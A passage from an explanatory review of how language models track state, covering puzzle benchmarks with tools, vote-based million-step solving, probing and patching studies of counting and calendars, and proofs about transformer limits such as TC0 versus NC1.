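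Web search helped all the models that had it, but nearly always less than rewriting the puzzles did. Code was less useful. Giving GPT-5 a code interpreter lowered its score on the original puzzles, with or without search, while GPT-4.1 gained from code when it could also search. An ordinary code interpreter can check whether a date is a Friday, but it can't supply the year of an election. In the calendar conversion tests, code that called a converter took GPT-4o above 95 per cent, because the converter supplied everything the model lacked.

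The human estimate of 80 per cent for these puzzles comes from one of the two researchers, who attempted 30 of them with a web browser. It is therefore more comparable to the search condition than to the test without tools.

### A list of legal moves

Giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8 to 73 per cent, according to a summary of *ChessBench* in jonathan's blog post *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model* (2026). The post says that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the summary after initially disputing the blogger's view of how badly language models play. Neither the summary nor the rest of the post gives the version of Opus, the prompt or the number of moves, and the ChessBench pages they cite are the rankings for coherence, rating and accuracy.

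The 8 per cent figure is also hard to reconcile with the Lichess leaderboard. Every version of Opus listed there makes a legal move on its first attempt at least 85 per cent of the time, even with no thinking. The models see the current board at every turn but get no list of moves. If the 8 per cent is right, it must come from a very different setting.

Even a well-documented result of this kind couldn't show whether the model had lost track of the board or failed to work out the moves, because a list of legal moves makes both steps unnecessary. The summary includes this caveat but still attributes the errors to the lack of an internal board. A further test would give the model the current board without the list. If the illegal moves then disappeared, the model had lost track of the position, but if they continued, it was having trouble with the rules or with reading the board. The 27 per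 cent of moves that were still illegal with the list need another explanation, such as moves written in the wrong format, because choosing from a list requires neither step.

Han and Liu ran a test of this kind on small chess positions. The prompt stated the square of every piece, so the model had nothing to remember. It then added a new piece and asked how that piece related to each of four others. For example, if a black rook is placed on a8 and a white queen stands on a5 with nothing between them, they attack each other and share a file. When eleven open models had to answer at once, they got at most 1 per cent of the positions completely right, so they failed at the calculation even when given the board.

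Giving the models the results of the calculation helped, but less than it should have. With a complete list of the relations between all the pieces, Qwen3-4B answered 21 per cent of the questions correctly. When the list contained only the relations the model was asked about, it answered 71 per cent correctly. In most runs, the models were more likely to report a wrong relation if the list included that relation for a different pair of pieces. The three Claude 5.5 models, which could reason before answering, scored 73 to 97 per cent without a list.

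### Inserting errors on purpose

Another way to find a cause is to put a particular mistake into a model's work and measure how much worse the model does. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing and colleagues, 2026) did this with grid puzzles. In Bridges, the player connects numbered islands so that each has as many bridges as its number and all the islands are linked in one network. In Undead, the player places monsters on a grid with mirrors so that the number visible from each edge matches a clue. GPT-5 mini at high effort, the best of nine models, solved 24 per cent of the puzzles across six such games on the hardest of three levels.

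The researchers first had GPT-5 mini label the mistakes in 455 failed attempts by DeepSeek V3.2. They then gave DeepSeek about the first 15 per cent of a correct solution, altered in one of four ways, and asked it to finish the puzzle. Each condition had 300 puzzles per game. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with an unaltered start.

| Inserted error | Share of failed attempts with this error (%) | Bridges | Undead |
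|---|---|---|---|
| Committing early to a wrong path | 32 | −20.8 | −11.3 |
| Breaking a rule of the puzzle | 4 | −10.6 | −11.3 |
| A drawn board that doesn't match the moves | 18 | −7.8 | −11.7 |
| Going over the same ground again | 33 | no effect | no effect |

Counting how often each mistake appeared in failed attempts would have given the wrong priorities. Repetition was the most common of the four and did no measurable harm, while broken rules were rare but harmful. Maniparambil and colleagues suggest that a drawing that doesn't match the moves does less damage on Bridges because the list of moves is still correct, so the model can detect the conflict and correct the drawing. When a move breaks a rule, the drawing and the moves still agree, so the model has to check the rules to find the mistake.

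The effect sizes are not strictly comparable. Replacing the start with a wrong path also removed the correct head start, which may be why performance on Bridges fell most in that condition. The mismatched drawings were a mild form of losing track, since each of the last three boards had one wrong cell.

Changing how a puzzle grid is written prevented some of the errors. In an ordinary text drawing, two rows of equal width can split into different numbers of tokens, which makes it hard to tell which cells lie above one another. Writing the grid as integers separated by commas keeps the columns aligned. On Bridges, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 58.0 to 95.3 per cent and DeepSeek's from 74.0 to 91.3, averaged over the three levels. The puzzles were identical, so these models could already reason well enough to solve most of the boards they had been failing. But on Undead, the same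 format lowered DeepSeek's score by 26 points.

In the last experiment, an outside program kept track of the board and answered DeepSeek's queries about it. It could return a drawing or a structured summary of details such as how many bridges each island still needed and which islands were already connected. It never suggested a move. On 50 hard Bridges puzzles, DeepSeek solved 40 per cent without the program, 46 per cent with moves and a basic summary, and 50 per cent with all the structured queries. Adding the drawing to the basic summary reduced the score from 46 to 42 per cent.

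Maniparambil and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in Bridges puzzles is extracting the constraints from the layout, rather than reasoning about them. For example, an island marked 3 with neighbours only to its right and below it gives the equation x + y = 3, where x and y are the numbers of bridges in the two directions. DeepSeek usually began by turning the drawing into such equations, and a mistake in them would carry through to every later step.

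The change of format is strong evidence for this view. The experiment with queries is much weaker evidence, because its scores of 40, 46 and 50 per cent on 50 puzzles (20, 23 and 25 solutions) differ by at most five puzzles. DeepSeek also failed half the puzzles when it could ask for the constraints at any time, so extraction can't be the only problem on hard boards.

### A million moves without an error

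The experiments with longer tasks suggested that small errors accumulate until a long solution is almost certain to fail. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) corrected the errors before they could accumulate. Their system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

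Each call to the model covered one move. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned its move and the resulting position. An ordinary program passed that position to the next call, so the model never had to work from a long and possibly faulty history.

The program also asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was ahead of every other answer by three votes. Suppose that the model is right with probability p, that its attempts are independent, and that there is only one competing wrong answer. If the right answer wins with a lead of k votes after w wrong votes, that sequence has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping the right and wrong votes gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as the second, whatever w is. The chance of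 accepting the right move is therefore

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, a lead of three makes the odds 9³ = 729 to 1. Raising the formula to the power 1,048,575 gives the chance of a perfect solution:

| Accuracy of a single attempt (%) | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9 | 0% | 35% | 99.9% | Nearly 100% |
| 99 | 0% | 0% | 34% | 98.9% |

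Requiring a lead of one vote means accepting the first answer. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, each additional vote required makes a wrong choice about a thousand times less likely. A task with a thousand times as many steps would therefore need a lead only about one vote larger, and the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Voting works reliably only if the errors are independent. In two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. But in the full run, a few moves were unusually hard, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. The program also discarded badly formatted replies and those longer than 750 tokens. Roughly one in ten replies longer than about 700 tokens was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter ones.

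Voting makes results worse when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. If it is right only 40 per cent of the time, voting until one move leads by three selects the right move just 23 per cent of the time. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found moves where the model makes this kind of error in Checker Jumping, another of the puzzles from Apple's study. With single-move calls and voting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 20 per cent of attempts with 13 checkers a side, but 100 per cent with 14 and 96 per cent with 16. Success depended on whether the solution passed through one of a few positions that the model consistently misjudged. If length were the main problem, the scores should have fallen steadily as checkers were added.

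These positions differed between models, which makes them look more like quirks of training than a general limit. Pushkin and Abbé got past many of them by having the model plan eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one whenever its votes disagreed. Planning ahead can expose a wrong move because the move may lead to a visible contradiction a few moves later. With 12 checkers a side, this raised o4-mini's score from 16 per cent with voting alone to 56 per cent.

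### Does success with help count?

A model could also have solved the Tower of Hanoi by writing a short program, as o3 did with Sotala's sliding blocks. Meyerson and colleagues accept this, but say they wanted to test how well a model carries out a long series of steps and did not need the solution. Maniparambil and colleagues banned code for a similar reason. Wang and Dong argue instead that tests without tools no longer reflect how people use these models, since even free products can search the web.

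The disagreement depends on whether one is judging the deployed system or the model inside it. For someone who relies on the system, a correct answer reached with a tool counts in full, just as a person who checks a calendar is still considered able to tell the date. Choosing a suitable tool, writing correct code and understanding the result are also real abilities.

However, success with code is weak evidence about the architecture, because a program that keeps track of the discs would produce the same result no matter how badly the model tracked them itself.

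The million-move solution falls between these cases. The outside program passed the position from one step to the next and counted votes, but the model supplied every move. This is good evidence that a small language model can carry out each step when it has the strategy and an accurate record. It does not show that the model could invent the strategy or write a million moves in one continuous text. Still, it shows that a system built on such models can complete a long task without errors.

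Even a perfect tool doesn't help if the model fails to recognize that it needs one. ChatGPT's voice mode could have passed the question about "seventeen" to a stronger model but kept answering on its own. In the chess games run by Kolasani and colleagues, models could request the board and the legal moves at every turn, yet those without reasoning training lost most of their games through invalid replies.

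Some models also ignore help already in the prompt. Han and Liu gave Qwen3-4B computed facts about a date and told it not to recalculate them. On one type of question, it was right 98 per cent of the time without thinking and 67 per cent with thinking, because it recalculated the facts as it reasoned and replaced them with wrong ones. They recommend that a system check the model's final answer against the computed facts.

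## Studies of what happens inside the model

A model can give a wrong answer because it never computed the information it needed, or because it computed the information but didn't use it. Researchers can find out which happened in open-weight models by recording and changing the activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token at each layer.

### Reading and replacing activations

Probing means training a small separate program, a probe, to estimate a quantity from the model's activations. The simplest probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To find out whether a model keeps count of the letters in a list, a researcher records its activations on lists of known length, fits the weights to those lengths, and then tests the probe on lengths left out of the fitting. This last test is essential because, with thousands of weights and only fifty lists, some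 set of weights will match all fifty lengths even if the model keeps no count.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Patching tests for use. The researcher runs the model on two inputs with different answers, copies some of the activations from one run into the other, and sees whether the answer changes. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, score the effect as

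(D_patched − D_altered) / (D_original − D_altered),

where D measures how strongly the model prefers the original input's answer to the altered input's answer. If D is 6 on the original input, −4 on the altered one and 1 after patching, the score is 5/10, so the copied activations restored half of the preference.

### Counting identical letters

In *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (May 2026), Dai and Fan asked 126 model variants how many times a letter appears in a list such as "a, a, a, a". They started with lists of about 32 letters and gave each model longer ones while its average error stayed below 5 per cent of the list's length. Every model eventually failed. A typical model counted exactly up to some limit, then gave a round number such as 500 or 1,000, even when the true count was far from it.

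Dai and Fan (2026) later revised their study as *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*. They tested 205 models on increasingly long lists of letters, starting with a single letter, and set each model's limit at the length where exact answers were no longer the majority. The median limit was 50 letters and the highest was 627. The table gives some of the limits with reasoning off and on. "At least" means the model used up its token allowance before its limit could be determined from its miscounts.

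| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 618 | 622 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 179 | 132 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 445 | 404 |
| GPT-5.2 | 113 | 152 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94 | 96 |
| Kimi K3 | 54 | 51 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 |

Results from repeated tests of the same model can differ by 20 to 30 per cent, so the small differences in the table mean little. The drop from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 is much too large to be explained by this variation. Newer models can evidently be worse at this task, which suggests that the limit depends on the details of each model and is not common to all of them.

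Not all the errors past the limit are guesses. In 32 of its 47 errors, Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 too low, so it had lost a hundred but kept the rest of the count. When the researchers asked for only the last digit, it answered correctly throughout the range they tested.

The punctuation between letters also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 5 counted to 89 with commas between the letters but only to 19 with section signs (§). A general counting procedure would work equally well with either. Still, when Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 such formats, the models ranked in much the same order each time, so the format explains far less of the variation than the choice of model does.

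### The count inside the model

The first version of the study looked most closely at Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. The model made its first error at 27 letters, and on longer lists its answers settled on 60 and later on 100. Probes at four depths tracked the count closely until the answers went wrong, then stopped tracking it.

In the patching experiments, Dai and Fan gave the model a list of ten letters and inserted activations from lists of 1 to 26 letters. When they replaced the letters' activations, stretching or squeezing the inserted ones to fit ten positions, the answer changed most in the middle of the network, around layer 31. Replacing only the activations of the last token before the answer had no effect until about layer 50. The model seems to build up the count across the letters and pass it to the last token shortly before answering.

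The researchers also tried to repair failed counts by shifting the last token's activations to where the probe placed the correct count, but this did not reliably restore the right answer. The probe had found a pattern that correlates with the count, but the model may not use that pattern when it answers.

The revised version examined six other open models and changed the account of what happens at the limit. In the early layers, the probe's estimate kept rising with the length of the list, usually at a third to a half of its rate before the limit. In the last layer, the estimate fell as the list grew. The early layers therefore still hold some information about the list's size, but the later layers no longer turn it into an exact number.

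In a list of identical letters, the count and the length of the text rise together, so a probe might be reading the length instead of the count. Dai and Fan therefore mixed the target letter with others and found that they could read the count and the length separately. On these lists, the models gave the exact count only 10 to 48 per cent of the time, even though the counts were well below the models' usual limits. For four of the six models, the probe came within one of the right count more often than the model's own answer did.

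*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) reports a similar gap for short lists of common words. A probe near the end of Qwen 2.5 32B was right at least 75 per cent of the time at every length, while the model was right at most 25 per cent of the time at several odd lengths. It typically answered 12 for a list of 11, for example. The objection about length is stronger here because each common word in the examples was a single token. *RepProbe* (2026) found the gap in models that count repeated actions in videos, with a probe that read the same final activations the model uses to produce its answer.

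### Numbering aloud and running code

Dai and Fan tested 77 models with reasoning both off and on. The median change in the limit was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many tokens. A few models, including DeepSeek V3.2, gained a great deal.

Many models numbered the letters one by one while they reasoned, but in 247 of the 697 failed reasoning transcripts, the model ended up counting its own copy of the list instead of the original. In 96 of these it continued past the true end, and in 125 it stopped at a round number. One model reached 1,000 and then wrote, "Okay, that was a simulation of counting to 1000." A model can't tick off letters in the prompt as a person can on paper, and because every "a" looks the same, writing "57: a" doesn't tie the number to a particular letter in the list.

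Every prompt demanded a single number and nothing else, so this is not quite a test of numbering the items in the written answer. Dai and Fan didn't let the models run code either, but they did make two models copy the list into a tool call, a step on which code might depend. Claude Sonnet 5 copied it exactly up to 448 letters and Gemini 3.7 Flash up to 420, after which they duplicated or dropped items. If a model pasted the list into its program, code might therefore raise Sonnet 5's limit about fivefold but Gemini's by only a fifth, from 352 to 420. A program that read the original text would have no such limit.

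The first version concluded more broadly that all models "lack open-ended logical generalization" and cannot stably carry out simple learned rules. The revised study contains good evidence against this. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting limit of about 90, kept a running total through 320 additions and followed a chain of links between words for about 300 steps. GPT-5's limit was 101 letters, yet it could add more than 2,000 numbers in the test by Sinha and colleagues. Each step in these tasks has its own word or number, so the model can write down its place and find it again. The weakness is specific to items that look alike, so the revised version treats any connection with longer practical tasks as a hypothesis.

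### Weekdays and months on a circle

Calendar questions involve counts that start again after 7 days or 12 months. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the weekdays in order around a circle, with Sunday next to Monday, and represent the months in the same way. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that both models use these circles to answer questions about adding days or months.

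If a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, it could add days by rotation. Each day would be a seventh of a turn. Adding nine days would then mean 9/7 of a turn, which ends in the same place as 2/7, so the model would not need to calculate a remainder.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses a different method, although it also arranges months and weekdays in circles. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. When the researchers patched activations from the sum "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they patched activations from the month question into an addition problem, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

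The model does use circles for addition, but not calendar circles. It represents a number by its position on several dials at once, with 2, 5, 10 and more divisions. On these three dials, 14 is at 0, 4 and 4. In one layer, 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of the layer's total, do much of the computation for ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. Switching them off lowered the model's accuracy at addition from 95 to 24 per cent. Switching off only the two that distinguish odd from even made neighbouring answers more likely. If other models work in a similar way, a weak signal on the two-division dial could produce some of the off-by-one weekdays that Han and Liu found.

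Within one full cycle, Llama answered 92 per cent of weekday questions and 82 per cent of month questions correctly. Most of its errors came when the answer passed the end of the cycle, as with two months after December. When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from month questions that the model had got wrong, such as twenty months after October, the output was still the correct sum (here 30) 63 per cent of the time. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into the right month (here June), rather than simply recalling a wrong month. A general method for remainders would have handled that conversion.

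The weekday circle seems to consist of seven separate states in calendar order, with nothing meaningful in between. Engels and colleagues had reported that it represents time continuously, so that late on Monday lies a little towards Tuesday. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the activations of Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the circle and found that the model's behaviour hardly changed near each weekday, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Adding a clock time to a sentence shifted the weekday's position by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and adding "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activations along the circle also had almost no effect on the hour at which the model predicted a train would leave.

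These experiments used small models and short questions about weekdays, months or hours. They don't show how a model handles a full date, where leap years and the way the date splits into tokens also matter.

### Boards learned from lists of moves

In a game, the hidden quantity is a whole board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small model only on lists of Othello moves, and Karvonen (2024) did the same with chess. Probes could read the contents of the squares from both models' activations. Changing the internal board changed the moves the models predicted, so the models were using it. Engels and colleagues count the Othello board among the quantities that even the simplest kind of probe can find.

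These models learned a single game, and being able to read the board from inside a model doesn't show how the model works out what is on it. jylin04 and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* that the Othello model relies on many narrow rules, each covering a small part of the board. These rules could be accurate in ordinary positions and fail in strange ones. That would fit the results of Pleiss and colleagues, whose models made many more illegal moves in positions unlike those in recorded games.

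Dai and Fan looked for a similar internal state in a general chat model, Gemma 4 26B. They gave it the starting places of three to five objects and a list of swaps. When the model answered at once, it located a moved object every time after one swap and 88 to 94 per cent of the time after two, but only 40 to 75 per cent of the time after three or four. It could still report the last swap perfectly, so it had lost the result of the swaps but not the text describing them.

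The researchers looked for where the model kept the result by taking two histories with different first swaps and the same second swap. They copied the activations for the second swap's line from one history into the other, leaving the text unchanged. For objects whose places differed between the two histories, the model gave the place from the other history in 28 to 59 per cent of cases, compared with 13 to 39 per cent when the researchers wrote the model's own activations back. It still reported the first swap correctly. The activations on that line therefore carried some record of where the objects were, separate from the record of the swaps. With reasoning on, the model went back over the swaps and placed the object correctly in 38 of 39 cases.

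### Two ways to follow a shuffle

Gemma had difficulty after three swaps, but language models can learn to follow more. Li and colleagues trained small language models, mainly a version of Pythia with 160 million parameters, on sequences of 100 shuffles of three or five objects. The models had to give the new arrangement after every shuffle, without writing out any working. They learned to do this almost perfectly, nearly always by one of two methods.

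Neither method goes through the shuffles one at a time. In the first, the model combines neighbouring shuffles into larger ones, then repeatedly combines the results. For example, the three swaps from the shell game (positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 3) could be followed by a fourth, of positions 1 and 2. The first pair of swaps moves whatever is in position 1 to position 3, and the second pair moves whatever is in position 3 to position 2. A ball that starts in position 1 therefore ends in position 2, and the model doesn't have to compute where it was after the first or third swap. Each layer can double the number of shuffles combined, so seven layers can cover 2⁷ = 128 of them.

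The second method adds a shortcut. In its early layers, the model works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. Each swap changes the arrangement from even to odd or back, so an odd number of swaps can never leave all the cups where they started. With three cups, this rules out three of the six possible arrangements without tracking individual cups. The model then combines shuffles, as in the first method, to find which of the remaining arrangements is correct.

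Probes and patching both support this account. A probe could read whether the arrangement was odd or even from early layers in some models but not others. In both groups, each further layer let a probe read the correct arrangement after roughly twice as many shuffles. A model that went step by step would have gained only one shuffle per layer. Li and colleagues caution that this match is necessary but not sufficient evidence that the models use these methods, since the real computation is probably messier.

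The same model could learn either method, depending only on the order of its training examples. Pythia models already trained on ordinary text tended to learn the first method, while untrained ones tended to learn the second. When the researchers first trained a model to predict only odd or even, it went on to learn the second method.

The choice affects reliability, because models that used the first method generally handled longer sequences better. Past a certain length, models that used the shortcut could still tell odd from even but chose the wrong arrangement. With either method, accuracy was nearly perfect up to about the length of the training sequences and then fell steeply. A shortage of layers is unlikely to explain the drop, because the 160-million-parameter Pythia has 12 layers, which could in principle cover 4,096 shuffles if each layer doubled the number combined. The models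 had learned a real procedure for following shuffles, but it worked only up to about the lengths used in training.

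## What can be proved about transformers

The small models that Li and colleagues trained could follow about a hundred shuffles but failed on much longer sequences. More training might have extended that range. Theorists ask whether any training could produce a model that correctly follows sequences of every length.

### A fixed number of layers

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token, and a second step then processes each token separately. A layer handles all the tokens in a prompt at the same time, so it runs efficiently on chips that do thousands of calculations in parallel. This makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text.

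Each calculation in a transformer can only use results from earlier in its stack of layers, which limits the number of dependent steps in one forward pass. For a model with 60 layers, the limit is a small multiple of 60, whether the prompt has ten tokens or a hundred thousand. A longer prompt adds more calculations in parallel but doesn't lengthen the longest chain of dependent ones.

Many tasks don't need a long chain of steps. One person adding 1,024 numbers has to do 1,023 additions in a row, but a large group adding in pairs needs only ten rounds. A single pass of a transformer can only do tasks that fit into a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is.

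### TC⁰ and NC¹

Computer scientists study this question with circuits. A circuit is a loop-free network of simple gates, each of which turns some bits (zeros and ones) into a single bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each input length has its own circuit.

TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve with the same depth at every input length and a size that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The circuits use threshold gates, which check whether at least k, or at most k, of their inputs are 1.

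For example, suppose a light starts off and someone may press its switch at any of five moments. Five gates check in parallel whether there were at least one, two, three, four or five presses. After three presses, the first three gates output 1 and the other two output 0. Alternately adding and subtracting these outputs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, so the light is on. After four presses, the result is 0, so the light is off. A final threshold gate can do this last step, so handling a hundred moments takes more gates but no more depth.

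In NC¹, each gate takes at most two inputs, but the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Going from a thousand symbols to a million only doubles the depth. Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹. Most researchers believe that NC¹ also contains problems outside TC⁰, but no one has proved it.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that one forward pass of a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. They assumed that, for a prompt of n tokens, each number inside the model has at most a constant times log n bits of precision. That is enough to identify any position in the text, but not to encode a long text in one number. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the bound to precision far beyond anything practical.

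Merrill and Sabharwal think any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They note that their result applies only to sufficiently large inputs, so a transformer might easily solve small cases of a hard problem. They also note that it doesn't cover models that read their own earlier output, as those in every chat product do.

### Following five cups

The standard example of a task beyond TC⁰ is a shell game with five cups. The input is a list of shuffles, and the model has to give the final arrangement.

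Three cups are easier, because their shuffles reduce to two kinds of counting. Every shuffle of three cups moves the row round by zero, one or two places, and may also reverse it. Reversals work like the light switch, so threshold gates can compute, for all the shuffles at once, whether the number of reversals before each move is odd or even. If it is odd, the move counts backwards. The gates then add up the forward and backward moves and take the remainder after dividing by three. The depth is the same for any number of shuffles.

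Shuffles of five cups can't be broken down in this way. David Barrington proved in 1989 that following them is NC¹-complete, which means that any problem in NC¹ can be translated into a list of such shuffles. If constant-depth circuits could follow five cups through a list of any length, they could therefore solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same. Unless the classes are the same, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow five cups through lists of every length in one pass.

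The difficulty doesn't come from the number of possible states, as these examples show:

| Task, for a list of any length | Possible states | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Pressing a light switch | 2 | TC⁰ |
| Moving a weekday forward | 7 | TC⁰ |
| Shuffling three cups | 6 | TC⁰ |
| Moving through the Chinese cycle of sixty days | 60 | TC⁰ |
| Shuffling five cups, using only even shuffles | 60 | NC¹-complete |
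| Shuffling five cups in any way | 120 | NC¹-complete |

Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* that following a chess game is also NC¹-complete when the moves give only the starting and ending squares. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8 to e8, then found twelve moves that swap the pieces on a8 and c8 while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Similar sequences can swap other pairs, so a list of chess moves can encode any shuffle of the five pieces. The proof ignores the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw, so it does not apply directly to real games, which cannot go on forever. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the task easier.

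The limit on five cups rests on the conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹ are different. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) describes OpenAI's release in October of AI-generated solutions to 372 open problems, but none of the three it names from theoretical computer science concerns this conjecture.

### Models that carry a state

State-space models, such as S4 and Mamba, are an alternative to transformers that looks better suited to tracking. They carry a list of numbers, h, through the text and update it at each token:

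hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current token's representation, and the matrices A and B determine how much of the old state to keep and what to add.

Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are nevertheless limited to TC⁰ as well, even with several layers stacked. To make training fast, S4 uses the same matrix A at every step. Mamba lets the matrix vary but keeps it diagonal, so each number in the state is only multiplied by its own factor. The order of these multiplications doesn't change the result, but the order of shuffles does. If a ball starts in position 1, swapping positions 1 and 2 and then 2 and 3 takes it to position 3, while doing the swaps in the opposite order leaves it in position 2.

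Merrill and colleagues also found two small changes that remove it. One applies a nonlinear function at every update, which turns the model into a traditional recurrent network. The other makes the whole matrix A depend on the current token. A matrix can then represent a swap by exchanging two entries of the state, so one layer is enough to follow five cups. The first change makes the model harder to run in parallel, and the second might make it harder to train.

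They tested these predictions by training small models on three tasks with 60 states each and counting the layers each model needed to get more than 90 per cent of sequences completely right. Recurrent networks and the modified state-space model needed one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences of five-cup shuffles got longer.

But these three also needed more layers on a second task that lies within TC⁰. Either transformers can't do everything in TC⁰, or they can do this task with a fixed number of layers but didn't learn how in training. Merrill and colleagues leave both possibilities open, so the experiment can't establish that the complexity class caused the failures on five cups.

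In *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2025), Grazzi, Siems and colleagues later showed that common models of this type could not track whether a light switch was on or off over an unlimited number of presses, because their design kept the factors between 0 and 1. Allowing factors as low as −1 solved the problem, since multiplying by −1 flips a number's sign just as a press flips the switch.

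### Looking up two facts in a row

Another limit doesn't depend on any conjecture. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, which means applying one function to the result of another. For example, a text might list each person's mother and each mother's birthplace, then ask where Ana's mother was born. The model has to find Ana's mother and then look up her birthplace.

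They considered a single layer with H attention heads (parts that gather information separately), each of which passes on d numbers of p bits. If each list has n entries, the layer must answer some questions wrongly whenever

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n.

This is because the layer gathers information from both lists at once. It reads the birthplaces before it has identified Ana's mother, so its output has to work for any mother. The output must therefore include nearly the whole list of birthplaces, and a list of n entries with n possible values each holds n log₂ n bits.

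A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can pass on 32 × (128 + 1) × 16 = 66,048 bits. For a layer of this size, the bound guarantees errors only when there are about 5,300 entries or more, so it does not rule out a correct answer to a question about one family.

A second layer can also look up the birthplace after the first has found the mother. Chen, Peng and Wu extended the result to deeper models in *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024). They proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers L can compose L functions in sequence only if it becomes much wider as the input grows. Real questions seldom require chaining together dozens of long lists, but following a program's execution can.

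### What written steps add

A chain of thought removes the fixed limit on dependent steps, because each token the model writes becomes new input to the first layer. If the model writes the arrangement of the five cups after every shuffle, a fixed number of layers is enough, and n shuffles take n written updates.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, shows that the gain from intermediate steps depends on how many the model takes. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can track any system with a fixed, finite set of states, such as the arrangement of five cups. If it grows as a power of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Some of these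 results assume small changes to the standard transformer.

Peng and colleagues proved that when the number of functions to compose is not fixed in advance, the number of written steps a single layer needs grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of entries in each list. A deep model could reduce the number of steps by a constant factor by combining several shuffles in one pass before writing the result.

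However, steps add depth only if they carry a result. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which strings of dots worked in place of a readable chain of thought. Extra dots give the model more positions at which to calculate in parallel, but since every dot is the same, they can't carry a result back to the first layer. They could therefore help with calculations that can be done in parallel, but could not give the model an unlimited chain of dependent steps.

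Quanta also reports that replacing a model's correct written steps with wrong or irrelevant ones did not lower its performance on a formal reasoning task. The theorems show what a model could do with its written steps, but a trained model may use them differently or hardly at all.

### Repeating the layers

A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. It can gain depth on longer inputs by repeating the layers more times, without writing anything. If each pass combines neighbouring shuffles in pairs, as single layers seemed to do in Li and colleagues' models, a million shuffles need only 20 passes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) that a transformer can follow any system with a finite set of states if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

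*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) separates the effects of width and depth. Adding blank tokens to the input lets a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰, but nothing beyond it. Adding loops as well lets it solve larger classes of problems, and more loops extend these classes further. These results show what a transformer could do with suitable weights, which training still has to find.

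In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) propose a larger change: a system that keeps an explicit state and learns how actions alter it. They turned the written rules of the game FLUX into a simulator and trained game-playing programs on its exact states. These programs won about 79 per cent of their games, while language models working from text won 11 per cent.

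The programs had the exact state and had also practised this game, so the difference can't be credited to the state alone. Alaswad and colleagues blame the training objective more than the architecture. They argue that a model trained to predict the next token may learn to track a state, but that nothing in the objective forces it to keep that state consistent.

### Do the limits cover dates and small boards?

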